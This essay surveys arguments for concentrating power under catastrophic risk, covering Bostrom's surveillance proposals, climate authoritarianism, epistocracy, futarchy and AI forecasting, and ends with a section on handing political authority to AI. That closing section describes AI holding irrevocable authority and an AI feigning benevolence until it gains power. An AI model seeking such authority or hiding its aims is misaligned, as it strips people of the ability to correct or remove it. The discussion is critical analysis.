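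Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

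The default condition has three features. First, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many pursue money or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

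Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by using destructive power | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Global governance |
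| 2b | A great many people gain from small harms that add up | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that its users misjudge | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution and better risk assessment |

How easy a Type 1 technology must be to use before it threatens civilisation depends on how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions in that time, civilisation probably wouldn't last long. One of Bostrom's examples of Type 2a is a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless.

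### Why Bostrom turns to policing

Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Governments and scientists could instead delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This gives people more time, but it fails if defence stays much harder than attack.

Changing people's motives helps less than one might expect. Suppose 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. Halving the group prevents disaster only if more than 5,000 people are needed, which has a chance of about 7.5 per cent (log₁₀2 ÷ 4). By similar reasoning, Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the Type 1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Secrecy also fails once somebody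 else makes the discovery, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

That leaves policing that stops people before they act. As an illustration, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a name he says is intentionally Orwellian. Everybody wears one around the neck. It records and uploads video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and people monitor the officers. In one variant, the system sends anonymised video to 100 random citizens, and the authorities receive it only if at least 10 of them think it needs investigating.

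Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the tag cost about $140 per person a year. The total would be about $1.1 trillion for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. He thinks lower spending on police, courts and prisons could more than cover it. But he doesn't show that a tag would cost $140, and mistakes could be a bigger problem than the cost. If the software wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, officers would have to deal with about two million false alarms a day.

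Policing also has to work everywhere. If a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, one country that refused to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Some vulnerabilities therefore require an authority that can overrule national governments. Under his hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose a scheme on the rest of the world would be enough.

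Neither remedy clearly helps with Type 0, because Bostrom defines it as a case in which even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead. A state that had silenced its critics might be more likely to make that mistake.

### The dangers Bostrom names

Bostrom takes the drawbacks seriously, though he says little about them because he thinks they are well known. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might become bland and cautious. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress could end permanently, because no other country would be left to show that a better system was possible.

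Bostrom nevertheless doubts that the world can wait until a black ball appears. A biology laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how to kill millions with it. States would then have hours or days to act, but a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system operates would reduce the risk. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic.

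Whether surveillance is worth the risk of tyranny depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe that surveillance could prevent, and that it would work four times out of five. Surveillance would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by more than 4 points, and the tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, the world would be better off without surveillance.

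Bostrom offers no overall verdict on worldwide surveillance. He makes the conditional claim that civilisation would need it to have a *general* ability to survive black-ball inventions, and other considerations might still outweigh that reason for building it. People often read him as offering a verdict, however. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that the urn does contain black balls. In the discussion of the essay, its author treats worldwide surveillance as something Bostrom explicitly advocates.

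Bostrom's practical suggestions are much milder. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms, and suppliers could check their customers. He warns that these measures cover only some of the possible dangers and might work only for a while.

### The argument from scarcity

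Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) describes a problem much like Bostrom's Type 2b. Suppose 100 herders share a pasture, and an extra cow brings its owner $100 but does $200 of damage to the grass. The owner bears only $2 of the damage, so every herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin applied this reasoning to population and concluded that the freedom to have as many children as one likes had become intolerable.

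In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the American economist Robert Heilbroner expected population growth, environmental damage and conflict over resources to demand sacrifices that people wouldn't make voluntarily. He feared that societies would get through this only under governments that could command much more obedience than democracies can. William Ophuls, in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977), argued that liberal democracy had developed during centuries of exceptional abundance, when people could pursue their own interests without fighting over a fixed stock of resources. Once scarcity returned, he thought, they would again need something like Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign whom Thomas Hobbes had recommended in 1651 as the alternative to a war of all against all. In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), the Australian writers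 David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith proposed authoritarian rule by a trained elite of experts.

These writers were right that growth makes democratic bargaining easier. But their argument also needed to show that voters would keep refusing restraint as the damage mounted, and that an unelected ruler would impose the right restraints, and scarcity alone doesn't establish either claim. Hardin himself proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and a tax passed by a parliament fits that description.

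China did act on fears of this kind. An aerospace engineer, Song Jian, encountered such arguments and then pressed for the one-child policy, warning that China would otherwise face a Malthusian disaster. The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar and the China scholar Jeremy Wallace recount this in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), which argues against authoritarian responses to climate change. They think economic growth explains the fall in China's birth rate better than the policy does. The policy's harms included forced abortions and sterilisations.

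### When safety comes before the vote

The political theorist Ross Mittiga put the case in terms of legitimacy, so it doesn't depend on autocrats being wise. *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) divides legitimacy into two parts. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to keep its people safe and to be able to go on doing so. Safety includes access to food and water, relief after disasters and defence against invaders. Contingent legitimacy requires a government to use its power in ways that people find acceptable. Today that usually means elections and individual rights, but in other periods it meant having the right religion or ancestry.

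Normally a government can meet both requirements. When they conflict, Mittiga argues, safety comes first because people must survive before they can live well. Abraham Lincoln suspended basic legal rights during the American Civil War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, democracies postponed elections and restricted movement, often without losing their basic legitimacy. Mittiga would allow such measures only if nothing else could work quickly enough, they had a reasonable chance of success, and they went no further than the crisis required.

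Mittiga thinks climate change could meet these conditions, because it endangers food, water and peace, and little time is left to prevent its worst effects. If rights or votes stand in the way of adequate action, a government might be justified in restricting meat or censoring climate disinformation. It might also be justified in taking over energy companies, barring people with a history of climate denial from office, or creating bodies that could overturn a referendum against a carbon tax. He presents this as a warning that governments wanting to avoid authoritarian measures should act before they become necessary. He also argues that climate policy alone could not make a fully authoritarian government such as China's legitimate, unless the crisis became so severe that only abandoning liberal democracy could prevent collapse.

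In a review of Mittiga's later book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, Brinkmann (2025) points out that every society tolerates some crime and disorder, and that how much it should tolerate is a political question. A country that allows cars, for example, accepts a certain number of deaths each year. If citizens are entitled to decide how much danger is too much, a government can't override them merely by pointing to the danger. Brinkmann finds the argument for putting safety first convincing when the alternative is total collapse, but less so if climate change would leave people much poorer but still able to cooperate.

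Brinkmann also raises the case of Bangladesh, whose government may lack the power to protect its people from a threat it did little to create. That government would seem to be illegitimate under Mittiga's definition. This odd result suggests that Mittiga has partly confused the right to rule with the ability to protect.

### Cannot or will not

Lazar and Wallace reply that a crisis is not necessarily a legal emergency. Anyone can call a situation a crisis, and 2,364 governments at various levels had declared a climate emergency by late 2024, mostly with no legal effect. Real emergency powers let a state detain people or seize property. They are justified when a danger is too sudden for ordinary lawmaking and temporary enough for the powers to lapse. Climate change is urgent and dangerous, but parliaments have time to legislate. The complaint against democracies is therefore that they refuse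 to act when they could, and using emergency powers to get round that refusal overrides the voters.

In a constitutional democracy, these powers also remain under supervision. The government may act first and seek approval afterwards, but the legislature normally has to consent, and courts and voters can pass judgement later. Lazar and Wallace cite Weimar Germany as a warning, because presidents there used emergency decrees so often to get round political deadlock that Hitler's use of them in 1933 seemed less extraordinary. They add that because climate change is global, one country's emergency rule could hardly be necessary to stop it unless the other major states also imposed emergency rule.

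In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replies that he never supported authoritarian regimes and that he agrees emergency powers must be strictly necessary. He says that by policies to limit reproduction he meant measures such as free contraception and better education for women. He also denies wanting to ban people with unorthodox climate views from office, but this is hard to reconcile with his 2021 article, which lists such a ban among the measures governments might justifiably take, though only if necessary.

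Mittiga's better reply is an analogy. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and only large international efforts over several decades can prevent a catastrophe. Most people would call this an emergency, although it is neither sudden nor brief. Mittiga is right that the word fits. But a parliament could vote for an asteroid programme next month, so the example doesn't show that anyone needs special powers. They would be needed only if the parliament kept refusing, which is again the distinction between a parliament that cannot act and one that will not.

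Mittiga thinks legislatures refuse because the fossil-fuel industry and its allies have captured them. He proposes disruptive protest and citizens' climate assemblies, ideally chosen by lottery, with the legal authority to decide. He concludes that the best hope may be a politics "at once, more democratic and more authoritarian". The words "more authoritarian" are misleading, because in 2021 he defined authoritarian government as illiberal, undemocratic and concentrating power in the executive. An assembly of ordinary citizens that closed coal mines would be strict, and mine owners might call it illiberal, but it would not concentrate power in the executive. ZNetwork's *Eco-Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy*, a reply to his earlier article, had also called for more democracy in an "upgraded" form.

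The two sides are therefore closer on institutions than their exchange suggests, although Lazar still argues, in a later article on Mittiga's book, that Mittiga's case for authoritarianism fails every step of a test of necessity. Lazar and Wallace also insist, in *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), that they weren't attacking a straw man. They have a point, since Shearman and Smith did want authoritarian rule, but Mittiga is a poor example of that view.

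### How much power the arguments justify

*Democracy and Climate Action*, a commentary on Mittiga's article, asks whether "authoritarian governance" means authoritarian regimes or authoritarian policies that a democracy adopts. The same question applies to Bostrom and the writers on scarcity. A parliament that bans petrol cars despite loud protests has adopted a harsh policy, but voters can still replace their government at the next election, which they can't do under an authoritarian regime.

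The case for a permanent authoritarian regime is weak. Its defenders would have to show that no democracy could adopt the necessary measures, that an autocrat would adopt them, and that power could never safely return to the voters. The policing Bostrom describes is aimed at acts that almost everyone abhors, so a majority could well vote for it. He doesn't think climate change requires intensive surveillance, because emissions build up slowly and the authorities can punish polluters afterwards. Abolishing elections would not remove the influence of industry either. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), another response to Lazar and Wallace, observes that interests that profit from carbon can capture policy in both autocracies and democracies.

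Temporary emergency powers suit an epidemic or an attack, which arrives suddenly and eventually ends. They suit climate change badly, because an emergency that ran from Mittiga's 2021 article to 2050, the usual target date for net-zero emissions, would last almost six five-year parliamentary terms. They don't suit a black ball either, because a published recipe for a weapon remains usable indefinitely.

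A legislature can still prepare for sudden dangers through ordinary law. Szombati (2025), in *Why Eco-Authoritarianism Is Not the Solution*, discusses with Lazar and Wallace how well-designed emergency legislation could be useful. Lazar and Wallace's essay gives an example from British Columbia, where the authorities had ignored the Tsilhqot'in Nation's knowledge of wildfires on its land. The province's new approach, still largely untested, lets Indigenous and local governments agree evacuation plans with it long before a fire, so that they can deliberate first and still act quickly when one starts. By Lazar and Wallace's reasoning, ordinary lawmaking should also decide whether to build Bostrom's monitoring system, because there is time to debate it now, even if there would be none once the danger appeared.

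For known dangers, the arguments mostly support strong regulation within a democracy, such as carbon limits and controls on DNA synthesis. But if almost anyone could make a catastrophic weapon from common materials, licences and inspections would fail. Only something like the freedom tag might work, and it would have to stay in place for as long as people remembered how to make the weapon. A democracy could adopt the tag by an honest vote and continue to hold elections. But any party that wanted to remove the tag would have to organise its campaign under surveillance by the government.

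## Rule by experts or prediction markets

Shearman and Smith wanted trained experts to rule because they expected voters to refuse the sacrifices that climate change required. The American philosopher Jason Brennan thinks voters do badly at ordinary government too, but his proposal in *Against Democracy* (2016) is milder. He would keep elections, courts and constitutional limits but adopt epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. Others who share his view of voters would rather rely on betting markets than on people who have passed an exam.

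### Brennan's case against equal votes

In a country with 210 million eligible voters, one vote almost never changes the result. Someone who spends fifty hours studying trade policy gets almost none of the benefit, so most people don't bother. The economist Robin Hanson (2007) cites surveys in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* in which only 29 per cent of American adults could name their member of Congress. Brennan calls people who ignore politics "hobbits" and people who follow it like sports fans "hooligans". He thinks nearly everyone falls somewhere between the two and very few are "vulcans", who weigh evidence without bias.

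Elections can turn out well even when voters know little, because random mistakes can cancel out and people can take cues from a party or newspaper they trust. Hanson quotes the political scientists Page and Shapiro, who found that Americans' collective opinion was stable and responded sensibly to new information on most domestic matters. Mistakes that most voters share do more damage. For example, a majority that doesn't understand what import quotas do to prices can elect politicians who support the quotas.

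Brennan also argues from rights. If jurors convict a defendant without listening to the evidence, the verdict is unjust even if the defendant is guilty. Voters impose taxes, prison sentences and wars on people who had no say or voted the other way, so he thinks they owe those people the same care. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* concludes that universal suffrage is unjust. Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems unjust too, since people can reasonably object to how it distributes power, but he considers it less unjust. Unlike jurors, voters must live under what they decide, which is one reason to doubt that competence alone gives anyone a right to rule.

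### Exams, vetoes and simulated voters

Brennan rejects philosopher-kings. In *Against Democracy*, a summary of his argument in The National Interest, he says any reasonable epistocracy would spread power widely and keep the usual checks and balances. One form, restricted suffrage, lets only people who pass a test of basic political knowledge vote or stand for office. Another, plural voting, gives everyone one vote and those who pass extra votes. Britain had something similar until Parliament decided in 1948 to abolish the university seats, which had given many graduates a second vote.

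Giving experts a veto would leave elections as they are. A council whose members had passed demanding exams could strike down laws but not make them. It might stop a foolish tariff, but it couldn't make a reluctant parliament act on climate change.

One of Brennan's proposals is to count votes as if the voters were informed. Everybody votes, takes a short test and states their income, sex, race and so on. Statisticians then estimate how a public with the same demographic make-up would have voted if everyone had scored full marks, and that estimate decides the election.

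This partly answers the objection that tests of competence favour people who are already advantaged. Imagine a vote on raising welfare benefits in which 80 per cent of the richer half of the country pass the test and 40 per cent of the poorer half do. Of those who pass, 30 per cent of the richer and 75 per cent of the poorer want the increase. If only those who pass can vote, two thirds of the voters are from the richer half and the increase gets 45 per cent. If statisticians weight the two halves equally, it gets 52.5 per cent and passes. But the method assumes that poorer people who failed the test would, if informed, agree with the poorer people who passed. The result is also harder to check than a count of ballots, because few people can audit a statistical model.

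Brennan also replies that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, so those without a vote needn't lose out. Hanson cites evidence that voters are not very selfish. But well-meaning voters can be ignorant of lives unlike their own, and the people who write the test may not mean well. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until federal law stopped them in 1965.

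Experts also share blind spots, particularly if they had the same training. For example, Song Jian, a distinguished engineer, pressed for China's one-child policy. In his manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson adds that experts with power might use it for their own benefit, and would soon stop being the people who knew most. He wants a system in which anyone who knows better than the experts can make money by proving it.

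### Voting on goals and betting on policies

Under futarchy, elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement, but would no longer choose policies. The measure might start from gross domestic product and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Whenever prices in a betting market clearly indicated that a proposal would raise expected welfare, it would become law.

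Suppose someone proposes a national rail network, and statisticians will measure the welfare index, which runs from 0 to 100, in five years. An exchange offers two contracts that each pay $1 per point on the index. One counts only if the country adopts the plan, and the other only if the country rejects it. Traders who expect the index to reach 65 with the rail network will buy the "adopted" contract at any price below $65, which pushes its price up. Traders who expect a lower index will sell.

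When trading closes, the "adopted" contract costs $62 and the "rejected" contract $58. These prices imply that the railways would raise welfare by four points, so the plan becomes law. The exchange cancels all trades in the "rejected" contract and refunds the money. Five years later, someone who bought the "adopted" contract at $62 makes $3 if the index stands at 65 and loses $7 if it stands at 55. Nobody can find out whether 58 was a good estimate, because the plan wasn't rejected.

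Hanson expects such prices to be well informed because people who trade on bad judgement lose money and eventually stop. He reports that election betting markets beat major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and that a market inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. This is good evidence that markets can predict events, but futarchy also depends on markets predicting what a policy will cause, which is harder.

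### When the better price is the worse policy

The railway contracts could trade at 62 and 58 even if the railways did harm. Suppose the market only advises ministers, who tend to approve big projects when confidential Treasury figures point to a boom. Without the railways, the index will reach 66 in a boom and 54 in a slump, and building them will lower it by one point either way. If three quarters of the cases in which ministers approve the plan are booms, the "adopted" contract is worth 0.75 × 66 + 0.25 × 54 − 1 = 62. If only a third of the cases in which they reject it are booms, the "rejected" contract is worth 58. Traders have priced both contracts correctly, but the "adopted" contract is worth four points more only because ministers are more likely to approve the plan when a boom is coming.

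Making the market's result binding would remove the ministers' discretion, but the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that prices can still mislead. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time, while coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for coin B because if somebody discovers that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. When Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, they bid the price of coin B far above that of coin A.

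Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias appears only when new information arrives after traders set prices but before the decision. He would announce the time of each decision just beforehand and also let people with the decision-makers' information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market could offer "wait" as a third option at every step. Making some decisions at random would also work, because a policy adopted at random can't be a sign of good times.

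Hanson's answer deals with the coin example, but Dynomight is right that every repair has drawbacks. If a lottery settled one proposal in twenty and only bets on those proposals counted, traders would get refunds on the other nineteen and have much less reason to study any proposal. No country would accept random decisions about war, though a city might accept them about bus routes. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders also benefit from the error, because they can profit from betting on the nation's general prospects while the public suffers from the bad policy.

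### What AI forecasters change

Futarchy would need skilled traders in thousands of markets, many of them on dull subjects, and AI could now supply them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in late August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won.

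Metaculus, the forecasting site behind the contest, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every bot. Some bots also make money. One company founder told Alexander (2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market.

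These are mostly forecasts of what will happen, whereas futarchy depends on forecasts of what would happen if a country adopted a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse on them. Experts there told Alexander (2026), for *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that a year later AI was probably still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

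AI might eventually estimate a policy's effects by combining many conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no background facts, such as whether the country is at war, have 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. That is far too many for a human team to forecast, but an AI could do it easily and then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies of how well it works. The institute is testing the method in the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what follows.

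AI forecasters also misjudge some questions. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters saw a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by September. If most traders in a futarchy used the same few models, one such error could distort every market at once.

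### The first trials

No country has tried futarchy. Its main users are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that manage shared funds through rules and votes on a blockchain. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published in October 2026, counts 22 DAOs that use decision markets to govern a combined $50.5 million, an average of about $2.3 million.

Optimism, which supports a network of linked blockchains, compared futarchy with its grants council in 2025. A prediction market and the council each chose five of the same 22 projects for a grant, aiming to attract the most deposits to the network over 84 days. They agreed on two. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the market's choices attracted about $32.5 million more than the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of a grant.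 But the market also chose the worst performer, and its forecasts for its five choices totaled $239 million, about $200 million too high. The traders used play money, so they lost no money by exaggerating.

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* then tested whether the grants themselves had any effect. Their apparent effect was no longer statistically significant after the analysis controlled for each project's earlier growth. The market may therefore have picked projects that would have grown anyway, which is the confusion Dynomight describes.

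The Uniswap Foundation, which funds work on a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a real-money trial in July 2025. *Piloting Conditional Funding Markets for Unichain Growth* (Geer, 2025) reports that 29 people traded more than $70,000 to decide which of four lending services should receive $100,000. The winner, Morpho, attracted 11.8 per cent more in deposits than expected, but nobody knows how it would have done without the grant. Insiders also had more influence on the market than the foundation anticipated.

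### Buying a law

A rich company could try to buy a favourable law by bidding up the "adopted" contract. The standard reply is that traders who know the policy is bad can profit by selling at the inflated price. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* describes a case in which traders did this. Ben Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to push through a proposal to buy $50,000 of an organisation's tokens below the market price, and other traders bet against him until the proposal failed.

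But traders have to bet enough against a manipulator to make the manipulation unprofitable. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives the example of a consultant who asks a DAO for $1 million for useless work. The DAO approves whatever the market expects to raise the price of its token, so the consultant has to keep the token's "adopted" price at $1.02 when it is really worth $0.98, and loses four cents on each one bought. If sceptics sell 10 million tokens, this costs the consultant $400,000 and leaves a profit of $600,000. Sceptics would have to sell 25 million to eliminate the profit. If the proposal fails, the consultant gets a refund and can try again. A reader of the essay replied that approving one such payment would lead traders to expect more, so they would sell much more than the essay assumes. That may protect a DAO from blatant theft, but a subsidy hidden in a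 complicated bill would be harder to recognise.

The essay's solution is to have trusted reviewers reject abusive proposals before trading starts. Officials would then regain much of the authority that futarchy was supposed to give to traders.

Hanson wants insiders to trade because their knowledge makes prices more accurate, but a minister who could profit from a policy's effects would have a financial reason to propose it. Koppl (2026), in *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, argues that insiders already have the advantage in today's markets. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, lists recent scandals that include threats to journalists and suspected insider trading on military operations. He has run prediction markets for 25 years and thinks play money can be accurate enough. Play money would remove the profit from insider trading, but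 people could still benefit from getting a law passed. Optimism's forecasts are also a reason to be cautious about relying on it.

### Gaming the welfare measure

People can also corrupt the number that settles the bets. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) applies Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Servan-Schreiber's list of scandals also includes manipulated temperature readings. On the prediction market Polymarket, holders of a digital token vote on disputes about whether an event happened, and Fortune (2026) reports that a few large holders often decide the result. In a futarchy, whoever controlled the statistics office would have similar power over every law.

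The welfare index can mislead even when all its data are accurate. Suppose it includes hospital waiting lists, and someone proposes removing patients who miss one appointment. Traders may know that this will make nobody healthier, but it will shorten the lists and raise the index, so they will bid up the "adopted" contract and the proposal will become law. Hanson's broader index would make such tricks less rewarding, and representatives could change the definition after each one. They would then have to argue about how much a month's wait for surgery should count against a rise in wages, and such trade-offs already make up much of parliamentary debate.

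Futarchy is least suited to catastrophic risk. If a policy would raise the index slightly but carried a 1 per cent chance of human extinction, a trader who bet on extinction could never collect. Prices would therefore reflect only futures in which people survive, and the policy would pass. An AI can forecast without the prospect of winnings, so a government could ask it directly for the chance of extinction. But if extinction happened, no one would be left to score the forecast.

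## Handing authority to AI

A handover is the deliberate transfer of final political authority from people to AI systems. It goes much further than asking an AI for a forecast, which a government can still ignore. In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued about giving superintelligent AI this authority. The word "handoverism", which spread during the argument, covers both the view that humanity should do this and the view that it inevitably will.

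Many of the participants expected superintelligence soon. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195*, a weekly survey of AI news, that AI capable of overthrowing governments might or might not arrive within a year if progress didn't slow.

### The case for a handover

The main argument for handing authority to AI is that it would save lives. Supporters think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person can, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical, as Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*. To use an invented figure, if an AI in charge of a country's health system would prevent 50,000 more deaths a year than the ministers who run it now, keeping the ministers in control would mean 50,000 avoidable deaths a year.

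An AI that only gave advice could still save most of these 50,000 people. If ministers accepted 90% of its advice, and the advice they rejected was no more or less important than the rest, 45,000 would live. The case for a handover then depends on the other 5,000, who would die because ministers overruled better advice. Those are many deaths to accept for keeping the power to overrule, but people would need that power if the AI turned out to be wrong or to pursue a goal its makers never intended.

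An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead makes a moral case for handing authority to AIs that reflect philosophically. It argues that such AIs would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly, and less likely to cause a moral catastrophe. People have a poor record here. Governments permitted slavery for centuries, and many educated citizens defended it. But an AI that does better would be hard to recognise. If it condemned something that nearly everyone approves of, people couldn't test its judgement by checking it against their own.

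Others think human control won't last in any case, because of competition. Suppose two rival companies have equally good AI, which takes a minute to reach each decision. One company lets its AI act immediately, while the other has a manager who takes an hour to approve each decision. The first company will act about sixty times as often as the second. The second has to trust its AI more or lose its customers, and an army in the same position could lose a war. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon" and sees this everywhere. Roon writes that whatever goal an organisation starts with, it ends up hastening the machine future and giving more of itself to that future.

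This explains how people might lose control, but it doesn't make that desirable. A handover also wouldn't necessarily end the competition. If the United States gave authority to one AI and China gave it to another, each would still have to keep up with the other. The race would end only if a single AI governed the whole world, or if several AIs could make agreements that none of them would break.

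### Wanting it and expecting it

The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in October in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, Alexander distinguishes it from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. Handoverists, in Alexander's sense, put human interests first. They think aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably shares the values people want it to have, might serve those interests best if it were in control, a view Alexander finds plausible.

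Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that some people who reject successionism still want something to replace the biological species, provided that it is a transformed version of themselves. They hope to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers.

Many people expect humans to hand authority to AI but don't want this to happen. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a big AI company who thought a benevolent AI would end up ruling everybody permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other possibility once superintelligence existed, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. According to Mills, Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors", although he has also backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people keep some advantage.

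Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said people in the industry share an intuition that the change is inevitable, not a belief that it is good. Ball later adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which OpenAI published with a note that the views were his own.

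Ball told his Harvard audience that he despised the consensus and thought its adherents had misjudged the speed of change. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is good evidence that their timing was wrong, but weaker evidence about political control, because people can keep their jobs and still lose their say in government, as they do under many dictators. Ball also admitted that he might be mistaken. If companies run by AI alone began to beat human competitors, he said, many basic tenets of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

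### From "Kemalist AI" to "God"

Alexander's essay sets out several forms a handover could take. Parekh illustrates five of them with a slider that starts at "Today: humans" and moves through "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman" to "God". "Kemalist" refers to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic in 1923. Claude is Anthropic's AI, and a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud but does little else.

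These names don't determine how much authority people would keep. An AI president could serve a four-year term under a constitution or hold office forever. An AI night watchman might have very few duties, but if it controlled every weapon, nobody could dismiss it. The range of an AI's powers is separate from people's ability to take them back, as some hypothetical cases show.

| | People can take the authority back | People can't take it back |
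|---|---|---|
| Narrow authority | An AI directs air traffic, and parliament can return the job to human controllers | An AI guards all nuclear material, and nobody can overrule it |
| Wide authority | An AI makes every law, but a referendum can dismiss it | An AI arranges the whole world as it sees fit |

Alexander calls the last of these forms "God", and on Teslo's reading it is the one he favours. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". People's last decision would be whether they trusted the AI enough to begin. They could ask for their authority back later, but the AI would decide whether to return it.

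Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Alexander's condition is hard to meet, because an AI that wanted power for other reasons would also have a motive to behave well until it had that power. A mistake about a narrow, revocable handover would do harm, but people could correct it, whereas they could not reverse a mistake about "God".

A right to take authority back can also lose its value over time. A civil servant who was 25 when an AI took over would be 55 if the country voted to dismiss it thirty years later, and most younger officials would never have done the job. Schneier's worry about forgetting how to run a democracy applies most strongly here. To keep a real choice, a country would have to keep training people to govern, and probably let them govern from time to time.

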